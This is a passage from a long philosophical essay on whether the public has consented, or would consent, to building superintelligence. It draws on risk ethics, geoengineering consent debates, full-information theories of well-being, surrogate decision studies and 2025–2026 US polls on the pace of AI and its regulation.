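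Superintelligence is a clearer case than traffic, even without an agreed threshold for acceptable risk. *Risk Ethics* contrasts driving with a one-in-ten chance of running someone over, which is unacceptable, with driving with a one-in-a-billion chance, which people must allow if anyone is to drive. Häggström would not object if his taxi driver suggested a maneuver with a 10^-30 chance of a fatal crash, since he takes a far larger risk whenever he crosses a street. But he takes a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction seriously, because it amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. A 10% chance is 100,000 times larger. A driver doesn't have to ask every pedestrian's permission because the risk to each of them is tiny, but that reason doesn't apply to a company that takes a 10% risk with everyone's life.

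A defender could reply that the threshold should depend on the benefits, and that a cure for aging would raise it considerably. *Risk Ethics* supports the first claim, calling a threshold that ignores benefits implausible. But surgery also offers large benefits at a serious risk, and surgeons still ask patients for their consent.

Hansson has two further objections to using informed consent for public projects. The first is that nobody can say precisely who belongs to the affected group. This is a problem for a factory but not for superintelligence, which would affect everyone alive. His main objection is that under informed consent people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should be helping to work out the alternatives. A worldwide yes-or-no vote on one company's system would have this fault. Some voters might want superintelligence in twenty years under international control,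 and others might want only medical AI, but they couldn't express either preference on the ballot.

### A majority instead of a veto

In his 2025 paper, Häggström asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is at the center of the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. "At present, we have none of this," he writes. He would want such elections even if nobody feared extinction, because AI companies expect to transform the labor market and every other part of society. He thinks doing that without clear democratic consent is unjust to everyone else.

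In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström goes further and proposes that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". He stops short of requiring everyone's consent, conceding that this would amount to a blanket prohibition, "which even I might say is a bit much". An American election could decide what American companies may do, but only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. A world majority would require more than four billion people to agree.

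Häggström doesn't say how large a solid majority is. If it were two-thirds, 2.7 billion people could refuse and still have to live with the risk. Like the outvoted neighbors of the factory, they would not have consented. So a defender of hypothetical consent may ask why a real majority should be any better than an imagined one, when both override people who say no.

One reason to ask people is that a real vote can go against whoever calls it, while a company that only imagines a vote can choose the result. Before a real vote, opponents can argue their case, point out what the company left out and propose changes. Even the losers have the same say as everyone else. In most elections they can also try again in a few years, but nobody could vote to undo a superintelligence that had gone wrong. That is a good reason to require much more than 51%, as many countries do when they amend their constitutions.

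A vote still doesn't settle everything a company or government owes to the people it puts at risk. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Pak-Hang Wong thinks a fair vote can make a decision legitimate, but that each person the decision might harm is still owed a moral justification. If a government launched superintelligence after winning a referendum, it would still have to explain to a young woman who voted no why she should bear the risk. Arguments like Frick's about each person's prospects might help with that explanation, alongside the vote.

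### What the debate on altering the climate adds

Häggström considers geoengineering, Wong's subject, perhaps the closest comparison to superintelligence in the literature. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for example by putting sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Like superintelligence, it would affect everyone on Earth, and nobody could opt out. The Oxford Principles, a well-known set of guidelines for governing geoengineering, recommend that researchers notify and consult the people their work affects, and ideally obtain their informed consent beforehand.

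Wong thinks many writers on geoengineering too readily assume that consent must be explicit. Nobody could obtain explicit consent from every person on Earth, and people who haven't been born can't give it. Even people researchers could reach would struggle to give valid consent, because scientists don't fully understand what the effects would be and a choice is hardly voluntary when refusing makes no difference.

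He also argues that the kind of consent people demand depends on the political system they favor. He draws on Steve Rayner, who suggested that explicit consent suits direct democracy, consent inferred from behavior suits markets, and hypothetical consent suits hierarchies. Rayner's definition of hypothetical consent was slightly different, since he meant consent to a social arrangement, but his scheme still fits arguments about AI. The claim that people consent to AI by buying it relies on the market kind of consent. Someone who says the public would agree if they knew what the experts know is asking the public to trust a hierarchy.

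This helps the defender somewhat. As Wong points out, people who believe in representative democracy don't expect to approve every decision themselves. They may think it is enough that people would accept the institutions that decide. On this view, a legislature's decision to permit superintelligence would not be undemocratic just because there was no referendum.

Wong describes a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer to replace informed consent with political legitimacy as the requirement for geoengineering. They say the decision must come from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. But no AI company represents the public in this sense, and even the US Congress represents only Americans.

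Wong also doubts that people could agree on the imaginary conditions that hypothetical consent relies on. Geoengineering could change the conditions in which people live well, and people disagree deeply about what a good life is. Superintelligence could change far more. One person may think a life of ordinary length is part of being human, while another wants to live for a thousand years. Both could be informed and reasonable, so a defender of hypothetical consent who assumes that informed people would want the longer life is already favoring one view of a good life over another.

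### Whether people agree by using AI

Some supporters of AI companies think people already show their agreement to AI every day by using it. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and most of them seem to have used it willingly.

Critics reply that many users know little about AI's downsides, such as the energy it uses, and that some use it only because they are afraid of falling behind at work. They add that many young people wish nobody had invented social media but feel pressure to stay on it while everyone else does. These are fair points about some users, but plenty of others know what they are using and like it. The more important reply, made earlier, is that using a chatbot is not the same as choosing whether anyone should build superintelligence.

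A more careful version is based on the risks people take in other parts of their lives. If they drive, fly and live near chemical plants, perhaps they have shown how much danger they will accept for a benefit, and a company may impose that much. Wong calls this implied consent and finds it weak even for geoengineering. It requires an objective way of showing that two technologies are equally risky, which nobody has when the probabilities are unknown. It also assumes that people apply the same values when they shop as when they decide public questions, and that those values never change. And it gives whoever measures the risks great power to declare what everyone else has agreed to.

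Everyday risks are a poor comparison for superintelligence. People don't usually accept a 10% chance of dying for convenience, and the accidents they do risk would leave most of humanity alive.

### Whether the public knows enough

Another argument against asking is that the public understands too little about technology to help. Henry Ford is quoted, probably wrongly, as saying that his customers would have asked for faster horses. Inventors introduced the printing press and the telegraph without a vote, and people are generally glad they did.

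But it was hard to consult large numbers of people before mass communication, and the telegraph did not threaten to kill everyone. Governments negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, which could kill on a vast scale. Those treaties are a weak precedent for asking the public, because governments made them and some were dictatorships. But they show that the people who develop a dangerous technology don't always get to decide what happens to it.

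A 2024 paper from Harvard's Ash Center says the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It argues that public debate has been about guardrails to limit AI's harms and has skipped the more basic question of whether people want AGI at all. It cites human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose to.

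Voters can answer that question without understanding how engineers train a neural network. Engineers may know better than anyone how likely a system is to escape control, but they can't work out from that how much risk a mother should accept for a chance at a longer life. Voters can also decide whether governments should enforce safety standards before a disaster or only punish companies afterward, and leave experts to write the standards.

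The complaint about ignorance is also a problem for anyone who relies on hypothetical consent. If nobody could explain superintelligence well enough for the public to decide, it is hard to see whose informed agreement the defender is predicting.

### A prohibition until people agree

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg covered in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement, mentioned earlier, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More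 than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

The prohibition proposed in the statement would change what happens if nobody asks the public. At present, companies can go on building more capable systems unless a government stops them, so the public's silence allows them to continue. Under the prohibition, silence would count as a no, as it does in medicine, where a surgeon can't operate on a patient who is awake just because the patient hasn't objected.

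Public support alone would not be enough to lift the prohibition, because scientists would also have to agree that the work was safe. This requirement protects people from being persuaded by advertising to accept something dangerous, but it also stops a public that understands the risk from choosing to take it. A dying man might reasonably resent that, since patients like Bostrom's often accept dangerous operations without having to wait for surgeons to agree that the operations are safe.

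The one-sentence statement leaves the most difficult details open: how much support counts as strong, who should measure it, and whether "public" means the people of one country or of the whole world. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that the companies had not "been asking humanity if this is OK" and that his institute had. But its poll, which found majority support for waiting, covered only the United States. Signatures don't measure global opinion either, because people who feel strongly are the most likely to sign.

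### A vote without a world electorate

No election covers the whole world, which is a problem for anyone who wants humanity to decide. Many governments don't hold free elections, and some would never let their citizens vote freely on superintelligence. Most children can't vote, though they would bear the risk for longest. If Häggström's majority has to come from a worldwide ballot, nobody could meet his condition in the near future. The condition would then be a prohibition in practice, which he wanted to avoid when he gave up on requiring everyone's consent.

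Separate national votes would give the most permissive country too much power. If 50 countries voted on superintelligence and only one agreed, a company there could still launch a system that put everyone at risk. To prevent this, the other 49 would need a treaty with that country or some way to put pressure on it. Häggström would start with strict regulation in the United States, where the leading companies are, and move quickly to binding international agreements. He expects China to be easier to persuade than many people assume, since its leaders probably want to avoid destroying the world as much as American leaders do.

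Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes someone in the AI industry on the idea of letting people "elect representatives to a new governance board", because outsiders would otherwise wonder why a few insiders get to decide their future. The piece objects that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public whether it wants their chatbots, let alone anything more powerful.

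Different communities could give or refuse consent in different ways. Wong describes a "contextual approach" to geoengineering, in which the form of consent depends on the technology and the political beliefs of the people affected. He cites Kyle Whyte, who argues that researchers whose early work could affect Indigenous peoples' basic needs should seek consent through those peoples' own laws and ways of making decisions. For superintelligence, some countries could hold referendums while others left the decision to their legislatures. Where a government allowed neither, independent researchers could perhaps still survey a random sample of its people.

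Such a patchwork would miss many people and weigh others unfairly. But it would give billions of people some chance to refuse, which a prediction of their answer does not. The lack of a world electorate is a good reason to accept an imperfect way of asking, but it doesn't justify asking nobody.

### The people who die while others decide

The strongest objection to asking is that people die in the meantime. If a successful superintelligence would cure aging, more people die for every year spent on campaigns and treaties, and those people never agreed to wait. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. On this view, launching and waiting both impose a risk of death on people without their consent, so we can't use consent to choose between them.

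The two differ somewhat if killing people is worse than failing to save them. Suppose a factory could make a drug that would save a dying man, but making it carried a 10% chance of an explosion that would destroy the city. He has a strong claim to other people's help, but hardly a right to have the factory run without asking the city's residents. The difference is less clear if a government bans the drug, because it would then be stopping people who want to make it for him, and it would owe him a justification. It could give the usual justification for safety laws, that nobody may endanger a city to save one person. That justification is somewhat weaker if everyone in the city is slowly dying too.

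How much harm the delay would do also depends on when people start asking. Countries could debate and vote on superintelligence while companies were still developing it, and if the vote was over before a system was ready, it would delay nothing. People who voted early would know less about the system they were voting on, but waiting until it was finished would also be risky. Wong reports that some writers on geoengineering worry that research creates "institutional momentum" toward using whatever it produces. A company that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a finished superintelligence would be a powerful campaigner for a yes vote.

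Even if a vote did delay a launch, the harm from waiting would have to be weighed against any reduction in risk. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. Even if the launch would have saved all of them, a year's delay could be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points. Better safety research might achieve that, or the campaign might expose flaws in a company's plans. If the year changed nothing except that people had voted, the only reason to wait would be their right to decide. That right might justify a delay of a few weeks, but a delay of decades would be hard to defend to people who were dying.

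Barnett doesn't think consent should decide the matter. He prefers a utilitarian comparison of costs and benefits to "rigid or abstract notions of societal consent", and he believes the benefits of faster progress clearly outweigh the risks for people alive today. A critic asked him to imagine 100 randomly chosen English speakers who spent several months reading about AI and questioning experts, then decided whether the world should speed up its development. Barnett guessed they would keep development at roughly its current pace, perhaps a little slower and with more regulation. He doubted that a call for a pause from the group would change his mind much, but said it would depend on the details.

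He gave two reasons. People think about public policy differently from how they think about their own lives, and he cares more about what they want for themselves. He also thinks a few months is too little time to master such a complicated subject, just as a few months of reading about vaccines would not qualify someone to set vaccine policy. Both are reasonable doubts about what the group's verdict would prove. But unlike the heads of the AI companies, experts who set vaccine policy usually get their authority from governments that voters can remove.

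Barnett can discount the group's answer without contradicting himself, because his argument is about what benefits people and doesn't need their agreement. A defender of hypothetical consent, however, claims that people would agree once they understood. If 100 people study the question for months and refuse, she has to explain why their refusal isn't evidence against that claim.

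## Whether anyone can know what informed people would choose

The factual premise is that people would agree to advanced AI if they understood it, but "understood" could mean anything from having read one good article about superintelligence to knowing exactly what it would do and what it would be like to live in the world it created. People might agree at one level of understanding and refuse at another, so a defender of hypothetical consent has to say which answer counts.

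### The better-informed self

Philosophers have mostly used imaginary well-informed people to explain what is good for someone. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, the same man with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, who makes no mistakes about how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus would want himself, if he were in Lonnie's position, to want clear fluids. On this view, which philosophers call a full-information account, what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed version of him would tell him to pursue.

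A defender of AI could say that people who refuse superintelligence are like Lonnie asking for milk, because they want to stay healthy and watch their families grow up but don't realize that superintelligence is their best chance of doing so. That may be true of some people. But Lonnie is an easy case, because he already wants to feel better and is wrong only about what would help. Anyone could find out what he would choose if informed by explaining dehydration to him and seeing what he orders.

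What someone would want for its own sake is harder to predict. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines another miserable traveler, David, who doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If David loves music, other people can guess that he would go if he knew, but they can't tell if he has never listened to any. Zhuang adds that if only a better-informed David would enjoy the music, it seems odd to call the festival good for the actual David, who would be bored. Others can safely predict that most people want to be healthy, but few people have any settled wish about living alongside machines far more intelligent than they are.

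Railton himself points out that giving someone more information can change him, so that his answer no longer reveals what he wanted before. He thinks this calls for caution but doesn't make the question hopeless, since even asking people what they want now can affect what they say. He also suggests working up to full information a few facts at a time, provided the order makes no difference, which he admits is a big "if". With AI, the order could easily matter. A man might end up in favor if he heard about a cure for his wife's illness before he heard about the risk of extinction, but opposed if he heard about the risk first.

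### Advisers who know too much

A fully informed adviser would have to know what every available life is like from the inside. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that anyone could. The writer Gwern summarizes his argument in *Against utilitarianism*. If the adviser has only read about a life, she misses whatever people can learn only by living it. If she lives all the lives in turn, the earlier ones change how the later ones feel. A woman who has already been a queen can't find out how exciting a village fair is to a girl who has never left the village. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she gets a fresh impression of each, but her impressions may conflict, and she has no obvious way to combine them.

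Suppose the adviser has to compare a life that ends at 80 with one that lasts 1,400 years. Eighty years might seem pitifully short to her after living for 1,400, but wanting 1,400 might seem greedy after 80 contented years among people who expected no more. She could report both reactions accurately and still not know which life to recommend.

Gwern replies that Sobel demands too much, because he assumes the adviser must never make a mistake, and no moral theory could meet that standard. One of Gwern's readers suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, neither life is better for that person. Both replies help full-information accounts, but the second doesn't help justify building AI. If half of a woman's better-informed selves would accept superintelligence and half would refuse it, she hasn't hypothetically consented to it.

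Connie Rosati made two related objections in a 1995 article, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. The first is that the adviser may care about things the actual person doesn't. For example, a man's adviser needs empathy to understand how he hurts his friends by pointing out their faults. If he has no empathy himself, he may not care what she recommends, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate lover would. The second is that an adviser who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and a callous one would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own to make her prefer either.

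Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also notes that both objections apply only to complete information. A theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that. Her article describes ordinary good conditions for judging, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Real people can meet that standard, which makes it far more useful for the argument about AI.

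### Lives nobody has lived

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that even a calm and well-informed person can't fully evaluate some choices in advance. Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way, and some also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. A woman can't accurately imagine what it will be like to be a mother, and motherhood may change her values, so she can't judge beforehand how good it will seem to her afterward. The vampires in Paul's example all say they are delighted, but that doesn't settle whether to become one, because the change itself may be why they think so.

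A 1,400-year life might change a person at least as much as having a child. After three centuries, a surgeon now devoted to her marriage and her patients might have had ten careers and barely remember the first. A world without work could change her much sooner. If AI systems perform surgery better than she does, she loses the thing she is proudest of. She might be miserable, or she might discover that she never liked the early starts. Bostrom argued in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia* that life can remain meaningful even when nobody needs to work, but Häggström suspects that most readers will react to its scenarios with something closer to "yuck".

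In reply to Paul, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has developed the view that people can treat uncertainty about their future values like any other uncertainty. They can find out how similar people fared, estimate the chances and choose accordingly. Would-be parents do something like this when they talk to friends who have children. The surgeon could talk to people who retired early or inherited a fortune, although they live in a world where most others still work.

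Nobody can tell the surgeon what living for 1,400 years is like, but she may not need to know much about it. At the 3% discount rate used earlier, the first century accounts for about 95% of what such a life is worth to her today. She mainly has to judge whether she would like a hundred healthy years, which is not so hard to imagine. If she grew tired of living, she could presumably refuse further treatment, but if the world were transformed, she couldn't go back to one in which people needed surgeons. Paul's argument therefore seems weaker against a very long life than against a transformed world.

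### How much to tell people

In philosophy, an idealization is an improvement we imagine in people before asking what they would choose. Complete information would be the wrong idealization for superintelligence. A person who knew everything would know whether a particular launch was going to kill everyone. She would agree to it unless it was, so she would never have to decide how much risk to accept. The defender therefore needs people who know a lot but not everything, and what they would choose depends on what they know.

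Suppose a woman cares only about how many years she can expect to live. Her yearly chance of death is the world average, 0.8%. Launching advanced AI today has a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise give her the 1,400 years Bostrom assumes. Safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. The table applies Bostrom's basic timing model to her choice.

| What someone tells her | What she compares | What she chooses |
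|---|---|---|
| Only the benefits | A very long life and an ordinary one | Launch now |
| The benefits and the risk | Launching now and never launching | Launch now |
| The benefits, the risk and the option of waiting | Launching now and launching later | Launch in a little over four years |

Her values and the facts about AI are the same in every row. A company that told her about the benefits and the risk, but not about the option of waiting, could truthfully report that she had agreed to an immediate launch. Informed consent in medicine requires doctors to explain the alternatives, and here, hearing about the alternative changes her answer.

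The defender could imagine that people reason better as well as being better informed. But people disagree about what counts as better reasoning, and what they would choose depends largely on which view the defender adopts. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to care less about next year's happiness just because it comes later. In a choice between launching now and never, correcting for this would raise the risk an average person should accept from 44% to 97%. Others think a clear-headed person would care more about future generations, which would delay the launch by years.

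Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to specify this kind of idealization in 2004 with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Gwern notes that this closely resembles the theories Sobel attacked, so Sobel's criticisms may apply to it too.

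Even if Yudkowsky's proposal could work, it wouldn't help a company that wanted consent before launching a superintelligence. Working out the extrapolated wishes of eight billion people would probably take a superintelligence, so the company would have to build one to learn whether people would have agreed to it. Agreement among those wishes also matters under the proposal, so if informed people remained bitterly divided, that would count against the launch even if a majority favored it.

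### How well people predict one another

Doctors face a much smaller version of this problem when a patient can't make decisions. Most US states tell them to ask a relative or another surrogate, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how accurately surrogates do this in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies asked patients which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to guess the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

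Later evidence is similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of surrogates' predictions for patients with dementia and other cognitive impairments, reports a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. In one study it covers, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand were considerably more accurate, so such discussions may sometimes help.

These surrogates were mostly close relatives predicting decisions about familiar treatments. Predicting what strangers would decide about superintelligence is harder, but statistics can help. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate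 afterward. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. So it may be possible to predict people's choices without knowing them personally.

The rule also gives Bostrom some support, because it suggests that many people want treatment even when the odds are terrible. But the patients in these cases would die without treatment, while most people alive today can expect to live for decades without superintelligence. The researchers could also write the rule only because pollsters had already asked people what they wanted, and nobody has comparable data on informed choices about superintelligence.

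Predictions are least reliable when the treatment is new. A study of 200 pairs of patients and surrogates, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between an established clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time, mainly because nearly every patient wanted the drug. When the choice was between the drug and an experimental trial whose design could change as results came in, surrogates did no better than chance. Of the 100 surrogates who predicted that the patient would join the trial, 43 were wrong. Predicting whether people would agree to superintelligence is more like predicting whether they would join the trial, because superintelligence is also new.

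Surrogates also made mistakes in the study of very old hospital patients that Bostrom cites. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, asked 414 patients how much of a year in their current health they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. On average, patients considered 9.7 months of excellent health as good as a year in their current state, but 6% would have traded the whole year for two weeks or less of excellent health. One surrogate in five thought the patient would give up at least three months more than the patient would. Survivors who were asked again a year later were willing to give up even less time.

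This supports Bostrom's view that outsiders undervalue life in old age, and suggests that people may come to value a longer life more as they live it. But Tsevat and colleagues found that neither surrogates nor statistical models could accurately predict how much time patients would trade, and they concluded that doctors should ask patients directly. The factual premise requires a similar prediction, about how much risk people would accept for a given amount of extra life.

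A defender could answer that predicting a majority is easier than predicting each person, because random mistakes about individuals tend to cancel out. But the surrogates in Tsevat's study tended to err in the same direction, and an AI developer who expects everyone to share his enthusiasm might consistently overestimate how many people would agree.

### A hundred people and several months

Somebody could help a random group of people understand AI and then ask them what they would choose, instead of predicting it. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposed legal rights for some AI systems, and commenters on the essay discussed whether the public had consented to AI at all. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies how to control AI systems with goals of their own, wrote in June 2025 that a substantial risk of a violent AI takeover could be acceptable if people broadly consented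 to it in exchange for the benefits, but he doubted that they had. Barnett replied that consent makes little sense for whole societies, and asked whether anyone had consented to agriculture or the industrial revolution.

Greenblatt then suggested the group of 100 English speakers described earlier. They would decide whether to speed up AI and how much risk of takeover to accept in exchange. Greenblatt suspected that Barnett wouldn't change his mind even if the group strongly disagreed with him, because Barnett trusts what people's behavior reveals about their preferences more than what they say.

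Barnett expected the group to keep roughly the current pace, with extra regulation for familiar problems such as job losses and harm to children. He also expected a significant minority to insist on staying ahead of China. He doubted that a call for a pause would sway him. He thought the exercise would reveal little about what people want for themselves, and that a few months was too short.

His prediction was reasonable at the time. He thought most policymakers, academics and other experts who had studied AI favored roughly the current pace, and that a random group would largely defer to them. But if the group defers to experts, its verdict reflects the experts' views, so even a favorable one would be weak evidence of what informed people want. The verdict would also change whenever the experts changed their minds, as Amodei partly did in 2026 when he called for slower progress.

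Barnett's doubt about preferences is his better point. A woman might vote for a cautious policy because it sounds responsible, yet want the fastest possible cure for her father's Alzheimer's disease. The organizers could allow for this by also asking each member what risk she would accept to her own life and her family's. The complaint about time is harder to answer. If several months of study are not enough, almost nobody will ever be informed, and nobody can check whether informed people would agree.

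Unlike Barnett, a defender of hypothetical consent depends on that claim, and she can easily make it impossible to refute. If a poll goes against her, she can say that the public is ignorant. If people refuse after months of study, she can say they needed years, or that they answered as citizens when they should have answered for themselves. If experts refuse, she can say that they are protecting their reputations. Any of these excuses might be correct. But if she accepts a yes from the same groups, her confidence doesn't come from the evidence.

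She could avoid this by saying beforehand what would count against her premise. She might specify the information people will get, the alternatives they will consider, the size of the risk and the share who must agree. Half the participants could hear about the benefits first and half about the risks, to see whether the order matters. If most of them still refused an immediate launch, she would have to give up the premise for that launch. Critics who are sure that people would refuse should accept the same test. Organizers have held real deliberations about AI, and although none can reproduce perfect understanding, the results can differ from what the organizers expected.

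### Telling people what they really want

A defender who loses such a test could still say that people are mistaken about their own preferences. Häggström calls this a kind of paternalism. He isn't against all paternalism, but he objects to giving people a chance of radical life extension by taking a 95% risk that everyone dies. That figure comes from the extreme end of Bostrom's tables. The charge of paternalism would sound less damning if the risk were 1%, but it would still apply, because someone else would be deciding what people really want and acting on it.

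People do make mistakes about what they want. Lonnie did, and many people who now say they would hate to live to 150 might feel differently if they were healthy at 149. Friends and doctors often tell people they may be mistaken, which isn't paternalistic because the person can listen and still refuse. It becomes paternalistic when someone overrules that refusal on behalf of a hypothetical, better-informed version of the person.

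A passage by Enoch that Gwern quotes helps explain the problem. We have a reason to keep fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a weak battery might make it wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no such reason. Similarly, it makes sense to imagine better-informed people if we want to discover what is good for them, since they can be wrong about that. But if people's agreement matters because they have the right to decide, replacing their answer with a better one takes that right away.

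Defenders of AI can reply that their opponents, too, claim to know what other people really want when they dismiss every supporter of superintelligence as misled by advertising. But opponents don't need that claim to justify a ban. They can accept that a dying man understands the risk and sincerely wants superintelligence launched, and still argue that he has no right to risk everyone else's life.

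## What polls say about the pace and regulation of AI

Most people who answer polls about AI have never studied it, but their answers can show how many would have to change their minds for the factual premise to be true. About one in six Americans wants superintelligence soon, so a defender of hypothetical consent has to argue that many of the others would agree to it if they understood it.

### A survey about superhuman AI

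Most pollsters ask about AI in general. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned one of the few surveys to ask about systems that surpass people. According to the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025.

Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They read that such systems might make discoveries far beyond those of human researchers, and that many AI researchers think the systems could arrive within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. They also read that supporters promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Respondents rated particular benefits and risks as reasons for or against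 building the technology.

Barnett's complaint about questions that mention only the risk therefore doesn't apply here. But nobody gave respondents a probability of catastrophe or an estimate of how much longer they might live, so they couldn't make the comparison Bostrom recommends.

| How should companies develop it? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | about 34% |
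| Answers the institute classes as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

Only 5% wanted either technology developed as quickly as possible. Opposition to superhuman AI was higher than opposition to expert-level AI, and the increase came entirely from people who thought it should never be built.

If a defender needs a bare majority in favor of building superhuman AI under present conditions, two in every five people who don't support that now would have to be persuaded by information. A two-thirds majority would require persuading three in five. That is a lot of persuasion, though not impossible for people who have barely thought about the subject.

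In separate questions about how to develop advanced AI, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the survey, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), calls the public's preference for strong oversight "a clear mandate". The institute published the summary three days before its statement calling for a prohibition.

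A campaigning sponsor can influence a poll's results through its choice of questions. For example, the institute asked how likely advanced AI was to cause significant harm "without proper safeguards", a wording that is likely to produce a high number. Polls by organizations with no such campaign are a useful check, although few of them ask about superintelligence.

### How Americans judge the pace of AI

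Those organizations have often asked whether AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers the same poll for the Associated Press. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers a similar question that the Pew Research Center asked in February. Around the same time, Fox News asked registered voters how fast the country was using AI, rather than developing it.

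| Poll | Respondents | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |
| Pew, February 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News, early 2026 | Registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | – |

The figure was higher in a May Economist/YouGov poll, in which 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

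The pollsters report similar majorities but differ more on everyone else. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave one of three answers. Some people who tell AP-NORC that the pace is about right may have no opinion.

In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) held this view. It was common well before Amodei and other company heads called for a slowdown in September, so people did not simply get it from them.

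Support for regulation is even broader. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% of adults thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026. Sixty-five percent, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

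In March and April 2025, three researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, surveyed 2,000 US adults for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). They asked how important it was that AI systems "that rival or exceed human levels of capability" have a responsible overseer who monitors them for safety. On a ten-point scale, 78% chose six or higher, and 48% chose ten. Respondents had little reason to choose a low number, since the question mentioned no downside to oversight.

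### Never, not until safe, slower, regulated

These answers affect the factual premise in different ways, and campaigners on both sides tend to run them together.

The 30% who would never build superhuman AI reject every form of the premise, even the modest claim that someone should build it eventually. Some might change their minds if they learned more. But even if only a third kept their view, that would be more than 25 million American adults, so a defender could not claim that everyone would agree.

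People who want to wait until superhuman AI is safe reject an immediate launch but may accept a later one. They partly agree with Bostrom, because waiting is often the best choice in his model too. However, the best launch date in his model can still leave a sizable risk, about 10% in one of the scenarios described earlier. Someone who takes "proven safe" literally would reject a launch at that risk.

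A respondent who wants AI to be safe might not mean that it must carry no risk. About as many respondents wanted AI regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment" as wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Regulators approve drugs with dangerous side effects when the benefits are large enough. Someone who thinks of safety this way could accept some risk from superintelligence, though probably nothing near a one-in-ten risk for a healthy adult.

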